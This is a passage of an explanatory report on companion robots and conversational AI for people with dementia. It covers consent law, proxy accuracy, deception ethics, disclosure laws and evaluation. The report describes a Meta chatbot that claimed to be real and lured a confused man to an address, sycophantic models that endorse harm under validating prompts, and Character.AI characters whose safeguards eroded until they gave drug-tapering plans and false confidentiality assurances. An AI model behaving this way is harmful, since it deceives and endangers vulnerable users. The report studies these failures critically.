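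The person's own reaction can override a consultee who favours their taking part. Researchers must not do anything the person appears to object to, "whether by showing signs of resistance or otherwise", unless they are protecting the person from harm or relieving pain or discomfort. If the person indicates in any way that they want to leave the study, the researcher must withdraw them without delay. The only exception is that treatment may continue if stopping it would put their health at significant risk.

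American rules rely more on the proxy. The US Department of Health and Human Services requires consent from a "legally authorized representative", and state or local law determines who that is. Most states have no law specifically about consent to research, so researchers may have to rely on laws about consent to medical treatment. The federal rules set no consent procedure for adults with impaired capacity, beyond requiring ethics boards to ensure that vulnerable people have additional safeguards.

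The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), a statement of ethical principles for medical research, also relies on a representative's consent. It adds that researchers must seek the represented person's own assent if that person can give it. Many ethics committees use the declaration, although it is not a law.

| | England and Wales | US federal rules | Declaration of Helsinki |
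|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides for an adult without capacity | The researcher, after a consultee's advice, which can block participation | A legally authorised representative | A legally authorised representative |
| The adult's own agreement | The Act does not require it | No set procedure | Researchers must seek it if the person can give it |
| The adult's refusal | Researchers must stop, with narrow exceptions | No set procedure | Researchers should respect it |

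The American federal rules are more demanding about agreement for children. eCFR's *§ 46.402 Definitions* (1983) defines assent as a child's "affirmative agreement", so a child who merely fails to object has not assented. An ethics board can waive assent if the children's abilities are too limited for them to be consulted, or if the study offers an important direct benefit that they cannot get elsewhere.

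The difference between agreeing and not objecting matters a great deal in dementia, where apathy is common. A resident who sits silently while an assistant puts a robotic seal on her lap has not resisted, so English law would let the session go ahead. Under the American standard for children, her silence would not count as agreement. NIH (2026), a guideline from the ethics board of the US National Institutes of Health, brings the rules for adults closer to that standard. It recommends giving every participant the chance to agree actively throughout the study and requires researchers to justify any plan to override dissent.

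Strict safeguards can also keep people out of research that might help them. Under the WMA declaration, researchers should weigh the harm of excluding vulnerable groups against the harm of including them. Most trials of robots for loneliness excluded people with dementia, which spared them the burdens of research but left their families with little evidence about whether the robots help.

### How two robot trials asked

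Moyle and colleagues took written consent from residents who could give it and from the next of kin of those who could not. They then asked each resident for verbal assent at every session with either seal, up to 30 times. Most residents had severe dementia and probably could not have explained the trial. Many could still have said whether they wanted the seal that afternoon, which is a much simpler decision.

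After written consent was given but before the sessions began, 27 of the 313 residents enrolled in homes with a seal dropped out because they refused or were unavailable, compared with five of 146 in the homes with usual care. The researchers counted the two reasons together, so the difference does not show how many residents disliked the idea of the seal. It does suggest that a relative's signature could not settle whether a resident would take part.

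The autistic children in the Qrobot trial were too young to consent, so Meng and colleagues obtained written consent from guardians and assent from the children. They checked at each of the three assessments that the child still seemed willing, and children could pause or stop. The researchers prepared guardians in the withdrawal group for disappointment and asked them to watch for lasting distress, such as disturbed sleep. Families could pause participation if the child became very upset, and could give the robot back after the last assessment.

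The paper's sample explanation for children mentions some questions and a short picture game, but not that the robot might be put in a cupboard for eight weeks. A child who loved the robot would probably have cared about that most. It is difficult to explain this to a five-year-old, particularly when the children who lose the robot will be chosen at random. But if a child agrees only to the questions and the game, the guardian alone has agreed to the removal.

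### Reading a refusal without words

According to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes*, researchers should respect "any signs of resistance" from the person. For participants who understand the basics of a study but cannot speak easily, NIH suggests agreeing on gestures such as a nod, a thumb up or down, or a raised arm to stop the discussion. Someone with advanced dementia may not be able to learn or remember these gestures. Observers then have to interpret ordinary behaviour, such as pushing the robot away, turning from it, tensing up or trying to leave.

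Some refusals are easy to recognise, as when the Auckland participant kept switching PARO off, but others are ambiguous. Anger among the Australian residents could mean that they objected to the session or to its ending, and a record of only "anger" would not show which.

A carer who knows a resident well may know that she closes her eyes when she is content or hums when she is frightened. Researchers could ask the carer about such signs beforehand, stop if they see signs of distress, and offer the robot again another day. If she reacts the same way each time, she is probably refusing the robot, whereas a single bad reaction may have another cause. Repeated offers can become pressure, so the researchers should decide in advance how many refusals will end her participation.

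Stopping at every frown could also deprive someone of an activity they usually enjoy. But when the benefit is as small as it is in most robot trials, missing a few minutes with a robot seal does little harm, while being made to sit with something frightening may do a good deal more.

### How well relatives know what someone would want

Proxy consent assumes that a relative can judge what the person would have chosen. Researchers usually test this by asking a patient who still has capacity which treatments they would want in a hypothetical illness, and separately asking the relative to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies. According to *Research Advance Directives*, proxies were wrong in about a third of cases.

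Even that overstates what they know, because guessing also produces some correct answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which patient and proxy agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 if proxies do no better than chance and 1 if they are always right. Suppose proxies are right 67% of the time. If patients and proxies each accept half of the treatments, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and κ = 0.17 / 0.50 = 0.34. If both refuse 70% of the treatments, chance agreement rises to 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and κ falls to 0.09 / 0.42 = 0.21.

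Results are similar when the imagined illness affects the mind. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71% across studies, with the middle half of results between 64% and 75%. In one of these studies, 60 proxies predicted what their relatives would want if permanently confused. The proxies were right 63% of the time on average, but accuracy ranged from 17% to 97% depending on the scenario.

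Proxies appear to predict a patient's wishes less accurately for research than for treatment. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and proxies imagined an acute stroke. Patients and their proxies agreed much more about standard treatments than about joining a study. *(Re)Conceptualising ‘good’ proxy decision-making for research* adds that proxies often struggle to work out what the person would want from research and can find the decision a burden.

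Proxies make these errors partly because they substitute their own wishes for the patient's. *Research Advance Directives* cites a study by Marks and Arkes in which 62.5% of proxies' judgments reflected what they themselves wanted for the patient. This can lead a proxy to refuse a robot as well as to accept one. For example, a daughter who finds robotic seals demeaning may refuse one that her mother would have enjoyed.

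Proxies seem to predict a patient's preferences better after discussing them with the patient. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* describes a trial by Barrio-Cantalejo and colleagues with 171 pairs of patients and proxies. Proxies who had a nurse-guided discussion with the patient about those preferences predicted 84.5% of the patient's answers correctly, compared with 50% and 58% in the other two groups, even though proxies in one of those groups had the patient's written instructions. Families could have a similar conversation about companion robots and chatbots soon after a diagnosis of dementia, while the person can still explain what they would and would not accept.

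Almost all of this evidence concerns medical treatment, and over 90% of the scenarios in the review of 16 studies involved keeping someone alive. Nobody in these studies had to predict whether a relative would like a robot. A wrong guess about a robot is also easier to correct, because the person can try it and show whether they enjoy it. Assent is therefore particularly useful for robots, but only for what the person can experience directly. A resident's smile doesn't show whether she would have let a company keep recordings of her conversations.

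### When the relative benefits too

A proxy may also benefit from the robot. If it keeps a man with dementia occupied for an hour, his wife can sleep, cook or leave the room. Family carers in the small Chinese study reported less strain. Care homes have a similar interest if a robot makes residents easier to look after.

English law covers only some of these conflicts. A paid carer cannot act as a personal consultee, and a nominated consultee must be independent of the project. But researchers must first look to unpaid carers, who often know the person best and also stand to gain the most relief. Excluding them would mean relying on people who know the person less well.

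A decision that gives the carer relief can still be good for the user. Without a robot's help, an exhausted wife may have to move her husband into a care home sooner, which he might like far less than the robot. The problem arises when the robot helps her but does nothing for him, or makes him unhappy. A second person who does not share the daily care, such as a friend or a visiting nurse, could check how he reacts. Evaluations could also report the carer's benefit separately from the user's, so that readers do not mistake one for the other.

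### From consent forms to terms of service

Most people who use a companion robot or chatbot are not in a trial. Suppose a man has dementia, and his daughter installs a companion app on his tablet and accepts the terms of service for him. Nobody assesses his capacity to consent or asks him whether he wants the app. No committee has considered the risks, and nobody is responsible for noticing if he becomes distressed. The terms may also let the company change the companion or close the service.

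The HRA confirms that the Act's research safeguards apply only to research, so they do not cover her decision. The Act's general principles still apply. If her father lacks capacity, she should act in his best interests and choose the option that least restricts his rights and freedom. But no one checks whether she does, and she may not know that the principles exist. Being his daughter also does not in itself authorise her to make a contract on his behalf.

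There are reasons to treat a purchase differently from a trial. Families make decisions about television, pets and visitors without an ethics committee, and requiring one for a stuffed toy would be absurd. Researchers also ask people to accept burdens partly for the benefit of others, while a daughter is trying to help her father. The lack of a trial's safeguards is more troubling when a system talks to him alone at night, adapts to what he says and records it. His protections as a customer depend on what his daughter thinks to provide, whereas a trial would have given him a consultee, repeated requests for assent and a right to stop.

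She could use some of these safeguards without any paperwork. She could introduce the app while sitting with him, ask each time whether he wants to talk to it, remove it if he seems uneasy, and set a date to review whether it helps. NIH's *Adults Who Lack Capacity to Consent to Research* requires researchers to plan how they will reassess capacity over time. A family has the same reason to reassess, because a man who understood the app in January may believe by June that a woman lives in the tablet.

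### Is it wrong to let someone believe the machine cares?

Some users believe that a robot is alive or has feelings. Philosophers disagree about whether giving these users a robot deceives them, and whether the deception is wrong if it makes them happier.

Robert and Linda Sparrow argue in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), an article about robots in aged care, that people want others to care about them, not merely to feel as if others do. A robot has no feelings, so someone who takes comfort from its apparent affection is mistaken about something important. The comfort may be real, but it depends on the mistake. On this view, people who give older people such robots to make them feel loved wrong them, even if every questionnaire shows an improvement. The Sparrows also feared that robots would displace human contact, and thought that even a cleaning robot could do so by replacing a cleaner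 who stops to chat.

The argument depends on the claim that a false belief can leave a person worse off even if it makes them happy and they never discover that it is false. Many people accept this in other cases, agreeing for example that a man whose wife secretly despises him has lost something, even if he dies content. People who think only experience matters to well-being will reject the claim, and for them the case against the robot would have to rest on practical effects, such as fewer visits.

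Amanda and Noel Sharkey took a less absolute position in *Granny and the Robots* (2012). They listed deception and infantilisation among six ethical concerns about robots for older people, alongside losses of human contact, control, privacy and liberty. Infantilisation is separate from deception, because staff can treat an adult like a child by giving her a toy that she knows is a toy. But the Sharkeys weighed these concerns against the benefits, and thought that carefully introduced robots could improve older people's lives. They later argued in *We Need to Talk About Deception in Social Robotics!* (2021) that a robot's appearance and behaviour can deceive people even if nobody intends it.

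Defenders of robot pets often point to doll therapy. Some people with dementia become calmer when they hold a baby doll, and some believe that it is a real baby. Carers who use the method commonly avoid calling the doll a baby themselves but don't correct someone who does. Mitchell and Templeton (2014), in *Ethical considerations of doll therapy for people with dementia*, note that a doll can promote well-being and respects the choice of someone who wants to hold it, but that it also risks the person's dignity and may distress relatives. Correcting the belief may also be cruel, because someone who cannot retain the explanation may be shocked again every time she hears it.

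The doll analogy works quite well for PARO, which makes seal noises and leaves the rest to the user's imagination, but much less well for conversational AI. Unlike a doll, a chatbot can ask for things, claim to be a person, contradict a carer who says otherwise and suggest that the user do something about it. Staff can tactfully avoid confirming or correcting a user's belief about a doll, but if they stay silent while a chatbot confirms a false belief, they leave the lie uncorrected.

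Another reply is that many users are pretending. Adults cry over film characters without believing that they exist, and someone can stroke a robotic seal, scold it and name it while knowing that it is a machine. If users are pretending, the Sparrows' objection does not apply, because the pleasure does not depend on a mistake. Most lonely older adults can enjoy a robot in this way, and it would be patronising to assume that they are confused.

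Pretence and belief are hard to tell apart in someone with dementia, who may move between the two within a day. What users say to the robot is poor evidence, since they may tell it they love it in either case. Their behaviour is more informative when acting on the belief would mean giving something up. A user who gives the robot seal her dinner, or refuses to leave the house because the seal would be lonely, probably believes it is alive, whereas one who is only pretending to feed it still eats her own dinner. Carers can respond to missed meals and outings without first settling the philosophical question.

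When a user's values change, it is also unclear which should count. A retired engineer who despised sentimentality may now spend happy afternoons with a robotic cat. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the values people held while competent should continue to govern their care, which would count against the cat. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser has objected that this neglects the person's present interests. In research, the Mental Capacity Act gives some weight to both. Researchers could not give the engineer the cat if they knew he had once said he never wanted such a thing, or if he pushed it away today, but neither his earlier nor his present wishes could require them to provide it.

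### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

A case in New Jersey shows how a false belief about a chatbot can put someone in danger. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, describes it from the family's account and the chat transcript. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef, had never regained his mental focus after a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away.

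On Facebook Messenger, Wongbandue came across "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona that introduced itself as an older sister. He wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused. He did not ask for a romantic role-play, but the chatbot said it had feelings for him and proposed meeting. He repeatedly asked whether it was real. It answered "I'm REAL", and later gave him a New York address and a door code.

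On 25 March 2025 he packed a suitcase. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, and Linda hid his phone. The police told the family they could not stop him. He fell while hurrying to catch a train in the dark, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

Meta had put a notice at the top of the conversation saying that AI generated the messages, and "AI" in small type under the chatbot's name. But the chatbot's first few messages pushed the notice off the screen, and a blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, stayed beside the name. Meta's internal rules did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet.

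The four abilities that make up capacity help to explain why the labels failed. A user has to notice a label and understand it. When the daughter told Linda, a retired nurse, that Billie was "an AI", Linda replied, "It's a what?" If she did not recognise the term, her husband may not have either. He would also have had to remember the small "AI" label as the conversation went on, and give it more weight than the chatbot's insistent messages that it was real.

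Wongbandue's questions suggest that he had doubts. A truthful answer would have reached him when he wanted to know, in words he could understand, and he would not have had to remember a notice. His daughter thinks it would probably have deterred him. Nobody can be sure, since he had already resisted his family's attempts to dissuade him, and a single case cannot show how often such things happen. But a company can prevent its chatbot from claiming to be human without knowing which users are impaired. That matters because a safeguard reserved for people diagnosed with dementia would have missed Wongbandue, who had no such diagnosis.

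Meta declined to comment on the death. According to The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm*, Billie's Instagram profile went offline, and Senator Josh Hawley demanded that Meta disclose its internal guidelines. But four months after the death, the chatbot was still claiming to be real and suggesting dates to a Reuters reporter. Livia Garofalo, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, called the death avoidable and predictable in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies*.

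### What the law requires companies to disclose

California's SB 243 and Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act both require companies to tell users that they are dealing with AI, though the two laws differ in scope. SB 243 took effect in January 2026, and Article 50 was due to apply from August 2026.

| | California SB 243 | EU AI Act, Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Companion chatbots | AI systems intended to interact directly with people |
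| When a company must give notice | If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human | Unless the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person in that context |
| Timing | No fixed interval for adults; for users known to be minors, a reminder at least every three hours of continued use | At the latest, at the first interaction |
| Adults with cognitive impairments | No special provision | An explanatory recital asks providers to consider age and disability if they intend the system for such groups |

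Both laws define the duty by what an ordinary, reasonable person would realise. A company may therefore owe no notice to a cognitively vulnerable person who is misled when a reasonable person would not be. The European recital partly closes this gap, but only for systems meant for vulnerable groups, and Billie was a general product that a vulnerable man used.

New York's rule is stricter about timing. According to Horwitz, chatbots there must disclose what they are at the start of a conversation and at least once every three hours. Repetition should help people who forget, but three hours is a long gap for someone who forgets a notice within ten minutes. Wongbandue's whole exchange with Billie was about a thousand words long, so he might have seen few reminders or none. More frequent notices would interrupt users who do not need them, and anyone may learn to ignore a repeated message.

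Neither the California law nor Article 50 expressly forbids a chatbot from contradicting the notice later. A regulator could argue that a disclosure is not clear if the chatbot later denies it, but a direct ban on claiming to be human would leave less room for dispute. It would also be easier to test, since an evaluator could ask the chatbot whether it is real in many different ways and late in a long conversation.

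These duties also don't address the Sparrows' concern, because they cover whether the companion is human, not whether it cares. PARO needs no label to show that it isn't a person. A user may know that a chatbot is software and still believe that it loves them and would miss them if they stopped writing. Neither disclosure rule requires the company to correct that belief.

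## How conversational AI differs from the robots that were tested

Trials of robots such as PARO, a robotic seal, are a better guide to some effects of conversational AI than to others. PARO cannot tell users that it loves them or answer questions about their medicines. Conversational AI can say almost anything, but it usually has no body for users to hold.

| Feature | Robots in most trials | Conversational AI | A forecast based on the robots would be |
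|---|---|---|---|
| Body and touch | A soft seal to stroke, or a humanoid that moves and points | Voice or text, usually without a body | Too hopeful about comfort |
| Speech | Animal sounds, or stored phrases and games | New replies to whatever the user says | Too gloomy about conversation, silent about harmful replies |
| Access | Sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, a few times a week | Any hour, for as long as the user likes | Mostly silent about heavy use |
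| Other people | A facilitator or operator | Often nobody | Too hopeful |
| Stability | The same device throughout | A model that its supplier can change | Silent about later versions |

### Body and speech

Much of PARO's small calming effect in the Australian trial may have come from the soft toy and the visitor who brought it, and a chatbot on a tablet provides neither. So PARO's results are poor evidence that talking software would calm someone with dementia. The exercises for autistic children often depend on the robot's body too. A robot teaches joint attention by turning its head towards a toy, which voice-only software cannot do.

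It is less clear whether a body improves conversation. *Personalized Socially Assistive Robots With End-to-End Speech-Language Models* (Fu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which university students did daily therapy exercises at home. A robot running a large language model reduced their distress more than a chatbot or worksheets did. Students may not be a good guide to people with dementia, for whom a robot can add difficulties. In *Cultural Feasibility of Conversational Robots for Dementia Care in India* (Lima, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), people with dementia talked to a smart speaker and two other devices. They paid less attention to the speaker, but one of the other two was harder to use because they had to say its name before every question, and many forgot it. They all used the speaker first, so novelty may have affected the comparison.

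A robot with a fixed repertoire soon runs out of things to say, but researchers can check every phrase beforehand. *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) describes a robot for people with dementia that uses a language model instead. The software retrieves a profile of the user, including favourite activities, emotional triggers and care preferences, then adds the memory prompt on the screen, the user's last words, and an estimate of their mood from face and voice. It uses this information to determine whether the robot should, for example, affirm what the person said or guide them further, and GPT-4o then writes the reply. That reply can suit the person far better than a stored phrase, but nobody can approve every possible reply in advance.

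### Access, supervision and updates

The Australian residents spent 45 minutes a week with a robot seal. A few other trials, including those of the Cornish robot pets, BOCCO emo and Qrobot, allowed use all day, but they lasted four months at most and their results conflict. These trials give little idea of what happens when a lonely person talks to a machine for hours every night. The month-long ChatGPT trial linked heavier use to greater dependence but did not show which caused the other.

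Most robot users also had help from a person, either a facilitator in the room or, with BOCCO emo, an operator who wrote the replies. A facilitator can notice that someone is confused, clear up a misunderstanding or end the session. People who use a chatbot alone don't have that protection, or any benefit of the facilitator's company.

A PARO seal behaves much the same from one year to the next, so a care home can buy roughly what the researchers tested. In their review *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care*, Qiu, Liu and Hao (2026) warn that commercial language models may behave differently from one version to another. The same version can also behave differently after a developer rewrites its instructions. A trial of the old version cannot show whether an update has fixed a fault or introduced one.

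Some systems change even during a study. *Integration of an Automated Conversational Service Incorporating Speech Analysis in Dementia Care* (Serban and Vaidyanathan, 2026) describes a British service that talks with people with dementia in homes fitted with monitoring equipment. Recruitment began in late August 2026, and the study will last at least six months. The researchers plan to add features in response to feedback, so the system participants use at the end may differ from the one they started with.

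### Why conversational AI might do better

The robots may have had small effects partly because they were poor at conversation. Older voice assistants had the same weakness. In *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents*, Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues (2026) look back on their work with 26 older adults with mild cognitive impairment and their care partners. Each pair had a Google Home speaker for ten weeks. When one user mentioned a 49th wedding anniversary and asked for gift ideas, the speaker replied that it did not know how to help.

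Seven pairs also tried medication reminders over 20 weeks. About 38% of their interactions came from breakdowns in the conversation, when people repeated themselves, rephrased or asked why the speaker had reminded them. A language model could handle many of these exchanges. It could also recall that a user keeps her tablets in a pill organiser, information the older system could not use.

Blavette and colleagues (2025), in *Acceptability and usability of a socially assistive robot*, found signs of such an improvement in a French geriatric hospital. According to Qiu and colleagues, the robot's usability score rose from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100 after the researchers added a language model, and its acceptability score rose from 15.4 to 22.5 out of 30. The researchers had also made other improvements, so the language model may not account for all of the gains.

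A chatbot is also cheaper, because it can run on a phone the user already owns and needs neither an expensive machine like PARO nor a staff of operators like BOCCO emo's. It can adapt to one person's language, memories and interests, whereas Pepper relied on assumptions about its users' culture.

Some evidence suggests that conversation itself helps. *AI-CONECT* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) cites the I-CONECT trial, in which trained interviewers held stimulating conversations with older adults who had mild cognitive impairment. It describes these conversations as an effective way to combat isolation and cognitive decline. Trained interviewers are scarce, so Hong and colleagues built a chatbot to follow the same protocol.

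The strongest case for conversational AI is that if conversation does people good and there are too few people to provide it, a cheap system that talks well could achieve more than a robotic seal. The robot trials do not refute this, since few of the robots could hold a real conversation. But the I-CONECT interviewers were human, and some of the benefit may have come from a person's attention. BOCCO emo's users said replies from people felt more authentic than replies from AI.

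### New ways to cause harm

Fluent speech also allows conversational AI to cause harm in ways that a robotic seal cannot, such as by giving false or unsafe advice. In the medication study, users asked the speaker questions such as "Are you sure I have not taken it?", which the old system could not usefully answer. A language model might confidently tell a user, without any record, that she had not taken her tablet, and she might then take a second dose. People who ask because they cannot remember would also find it hard to notice that the answer is wrong.

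Another danger is that a chatbot may agree with a user's confused or delusional beliefs. Language models tend to flatter users and agree with them, a fault known as sycophancy, partly because developers train them on people's preferences and people often prefer agreeable answers. Suppose a man with dementia says that the daughter who looks after him has stolen his wallet. A good carer would acknowledge that he is upset and help him look for it. A chatbot that agreed with him could turn him against her.

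Correcting a false belief can be cruel, as when someone believes a therapy doll is a real baby. If a man asks when his dead wife will be home, carers often respond to his feelings and change the subject, but they know him and can see how he reacts. A chatbot has to judge from his words, and perhaps his voice, whether his belief is harmless or he is about to go out at night to look for her.

Memory makes a system more useful and more intimate. Someone who struggles to remember names may be glad of a system that can remind her of her grandchildren's names. She may also come to feel that it knows her better than her visitors do, which could make it harder to give up. The system may also store mistakes. If a man wrongly says that his wallet was stolen and the system records the theft as a fact, it may bring up the accusation weeks after he has forgotten it.

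A chatbot can also ask for money or personal information, or persuade someone to offer them. Companies can charge for features that make a companion feel closer. Hengesbach and Winters (2026), in *No license required*, a report for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, note that the companion platform Character.AI sells a subscription that includes better memory. A user who fears that a friend will forget her may not be able to weigh that offer calmly. The chatbot Big sis Billie put Thongbue Wongbandue in danger by inviting him to an address, without needing to ask him for money.

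Even ordinary conversation can reveal private information. Serban and Vaidyanathan are developing software to help clinicians detect signs of cognitive decline in speech. A company with similar recordings might be able to infer that a customer was declining before the customer or her family knew.

### Studies of companions built on language models

Researchers have only begun to test conversational AI with the people most at risk. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* (Chan, Ng and Liu, 2026) reviewed 40 studies of people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment and their carers. Twenty-four of the studies involved robots, and eight used language models or other generative AI. Eight were randomized trials. The review found that large trials comparing language-model systems with usual care were still missing.

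Language models reportedly increased the length of conversations 18-fold, which suggests more engagement but not necessarily more benefit. Zubatiy and colleagues found that some of their heaviest users were unhappy with the speaker because they had to keep repeating failed requests. Fluent systems should cause fewer such failures, but a long conversation could still result from confusion or from someone repeatedly asking the same question.

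The evidence for lonely older adults without cognitive impairment has the same gap. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* found 17 studies, and only one used a language model. That study did not report the averages needed for pooling, so the review's pooled reductions in loneliness come entirely from older kinds of system.

Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence on robots with language models as promising for usability and engagement but weak for health outcomes. The robots interrupted people, repeated themselves and gave outdated information. One gave a fallback reply to 47% of logged inputs because its software could not interpret them with enough confidence. Few studies reported how often their systems failed or when a carer should step in. Some systems for people with dementia had been tested only on simulated patients or without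 any participants with dementia.

In *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people*, Satake and colleagues (2026) let 17 older Londoners try a robot in focus groups and gave eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka the robot to use at home for a week. Participants stressed that users should be able to control it easily. The researchers identified themes in the London discussions and then fitted the Osaka interviews to them. This makes the sites easier to compare, but they may have paid less attention to concerns specific to people with cognitive impairment. A week is also too short to show whether the robot relieves loneliness or becomes a burden.

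Longer studies are possible. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (Nagata, Satake and colleagues, 2026) followed five older people with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. Such a study can reveal problems that a one-week trial would miss, although five cases without a comparison group cannot show that a robot caused any change.

In Singapore, 140 people aged 60 to 89 who lived independently tried Ami Chat, a voice chatbot with a cartoon avatar. Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026) reports that participants were more willing to use it in daily life if it seemed authentic and the conversation felt close and reciprocal, but less willing if they found it more human-like. Participants who rated their health worse were also more willing to use it, mainly those who were less satisfied with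 their lives or had difficulty concentrating, so the most eager users may include some of the more vulnerable ones.

According to 凤凰网's *研究发现：老年群体更看重AI陪伴聊天机器人的真实感* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, human-likeness was associated with lower willingness to use the chatbot only after the researchers adjusted for how close the interaction felt. Among people who felt equally close to the chatbot, those who found it more human were less willing to use it. The researchers did not randomly assign people to more and less human versions, so the study does not show that a less human design would attract more users. *Why should I use social chatbots?*, a study of people with little experience of such chatbots, found no link between human-likeness and willingness to use them.

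In an earlier study, *Older Adults’ Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents*, Sou, Lau and colleagues (2025) asked 32 people for their opinions of Ami Chat after about 20 minutes of use. People's intentions after a first try may not predict what they do months later. Still, neither Ami Chat study gives companies a reason to think older adults want a chatbot to pass as a person.

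Evidence on autistic users is limited, and the best of it concerns practicing social skills rather than companionship. In a small American trial published in 2025, Lynn Koegel and colleagues randomly assigned autistic adolescents and adults to a waiting list or to four weeks of exercises with Noora, a program built on a language model. Noora presented statements that called for an empathetic reply and gave feedback on the user's answers. Participants improved both at the exercises and in conversation with a person, which is evidence that the skill transferred. But all of them could already hold a conversation, and the trial did not test an open-ended companion that someone might use for hours. Milton's objection to training only autistic people also applies.

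Conversational AI products are reaching people with dementia. Euronews' *How AI and robots provide companionship for people with Alzheimer’s* (2026) reports that French hospitals and care homes are testing conversational robots and an AI-powered voice. Dementia Researcher's *Free AI Companion Phones for UK Dementia Research* (2026) announces that the company Amical will lend its screen-free companion phones to British researchers at no cost, which could help fill the gap in evidence.

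### How well safeguards hold

Developers often instruct an AI companion to be warm and supportive. In *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents*, Lalwani and Salam (2026) tested whether this instruction makes the companion less safe. They used a language model to write 80 messages in which a user describes an unhealthy behaviour and asks for approval or help with it. The messages covered stress from work or study, eating disorders and body image, loneliness, and substance use.

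Six language models answered every message under three sets of instructions. The first set was empty, the second told the model to be supportive, empathetic and friendly, and the third told it to validate the user's feelings strongly and use very warm, affirming language. GPT-4o scored the 1,440 replies from 0 (poor) to 2 (good) on six measures. The researchers rated 144 replies themselves and found moderate to substantial agreement with GPT-4o's scores. The table gives average scores.

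| Measure | No instructions | Supportive | Strongly validating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids endorsing or assisting harm | 1.44 | 1.38 | 1.06 |
| Recognises the risk | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.26 |
| Suggests human or professional help | 1.26 | 1.16 | 0.75 |
| Keeps appropriate limits | 1.44 | 1.39 | 1.07 |
| Shows empathy | 1.69 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Offers constructive support | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.06 |

Supportive instructions made replies more empathetic with no significant loss of overall safety. Strongly validating instructions added no further empathy and made the replies less safe and less constructive.

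The average scores don't show how badly some replies failed. Each reply scored 0, 1 or 2, so the average and standard deviation together determine roughly how many replies received each score. On the first measure, about 25% scored 0 without instructions, 29% with supportive instructions and 44% with strongly validating ones. Most of the others scored 2, so replies that failed typically endorsed or assisted the harm rather than being only slightly worse.

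Loneliness was among the topics where safety fell most. One user wanted encouragement to extend a streak of days without speaking to anyone. Several replies praised this isolation as strength or independence, and one suggested aiming for 30 or 40 days. Such a reply would encourage a lonely older person to stay isolated, though a companion is supposed to relieve isolation.

Safety also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2 stayed safe under all three sets of instructions, while the Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen models became much less safe under the strongly validating ones. Newer models may do better or worse. Every test message was written to invite a harmful answer, so the failure rates do not apply to everyday conversation. None of the messages came from a real user or dealt with dementia.

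Lalwani and Salam tested single messages, so they could not see whether safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. Hengesbach and Winters tested this on five popular Character.AI characters, four presented as therapists and one as a psychiatrist. A researcher posed as an adult with anxiety and depression who disliked their antidepressant, and exchanged about 100 to 200 messages with each character.

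Two of the five eventually gave the user a plan for coming off the drug. One therapist character asked about side effects and whether the user had spoken to a doctor when the user first suggested stopping, in the 48th message. Twenty messages later, it still recommended reducing the dose under a doctor's guidance. After another 29 messages, it gave the user a schedule for reducing the dose, and it later told the user to "forget the professional advice for a moment". The psychiatrist character resisted for longer, but by about the 150th message it was also offering to help the user stop.

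All five characters also assured the user that the conversation was confidential, although Character.AI's terms allow the company to distribute and commercialise what users write. After the tests, the platform tried to draw the user back with emails saying that a character had sent a new message.

The test used one tester and one conversation per character, so it shows that safeguards can fail but not how often. It also does not prove that the length of the conversation caused the failures. The user's requests became more direct, from wondering about stopping to asking how to stop, and the characters might have answered the later question just as badly at the start. Asking that question in a new conversation would have settled this. Length is still a plausible cause, since OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its own safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges.

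If so, people with memory loss may be at particular risk. The tester kept returning to the same subject to probe the characters, but someone with dementia might do so because they had forgotten the earlier answers. A safe first reply would then offer little protection if the tenth were dangerous.

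## How to evaluate conversational AI for cognitively vulnerable people

Suppose a company wants to offer a voice companion to care-home residents with dementia. The companion is a bedside speaker that runs on a language model, talks about the resident's life and interests, and remembers earlier conversations. Researchers could evaluate it in five steps, each motivated by the robot studies.

| Step | What it should establish | The robot finding behind it |
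|---|---|---|
| Tests before anyone uses it | The companion hears people correctly and does not give dangerous answers | Kaspar's object recognition failed in a school's poor lighting, and a researcher had to step in |
| Supervised pilot | Residents accept it, and staff can stop it when something goes wrong | Some residents became angry during PARO sessions |
| Randomized trial | Conversation adds something that a recorded voice does not | A working seal had no significant advantage over a switched-off one in calming residents |
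| Withdrawal phase | Residents are no worse off once it has gone | Depressive symptoms rose in Auckland after researchers removed PARO |
| Monitoring after release | Benefits last, and updates do not undo them | Residents' pleasure in PARO faded over ten weeks |

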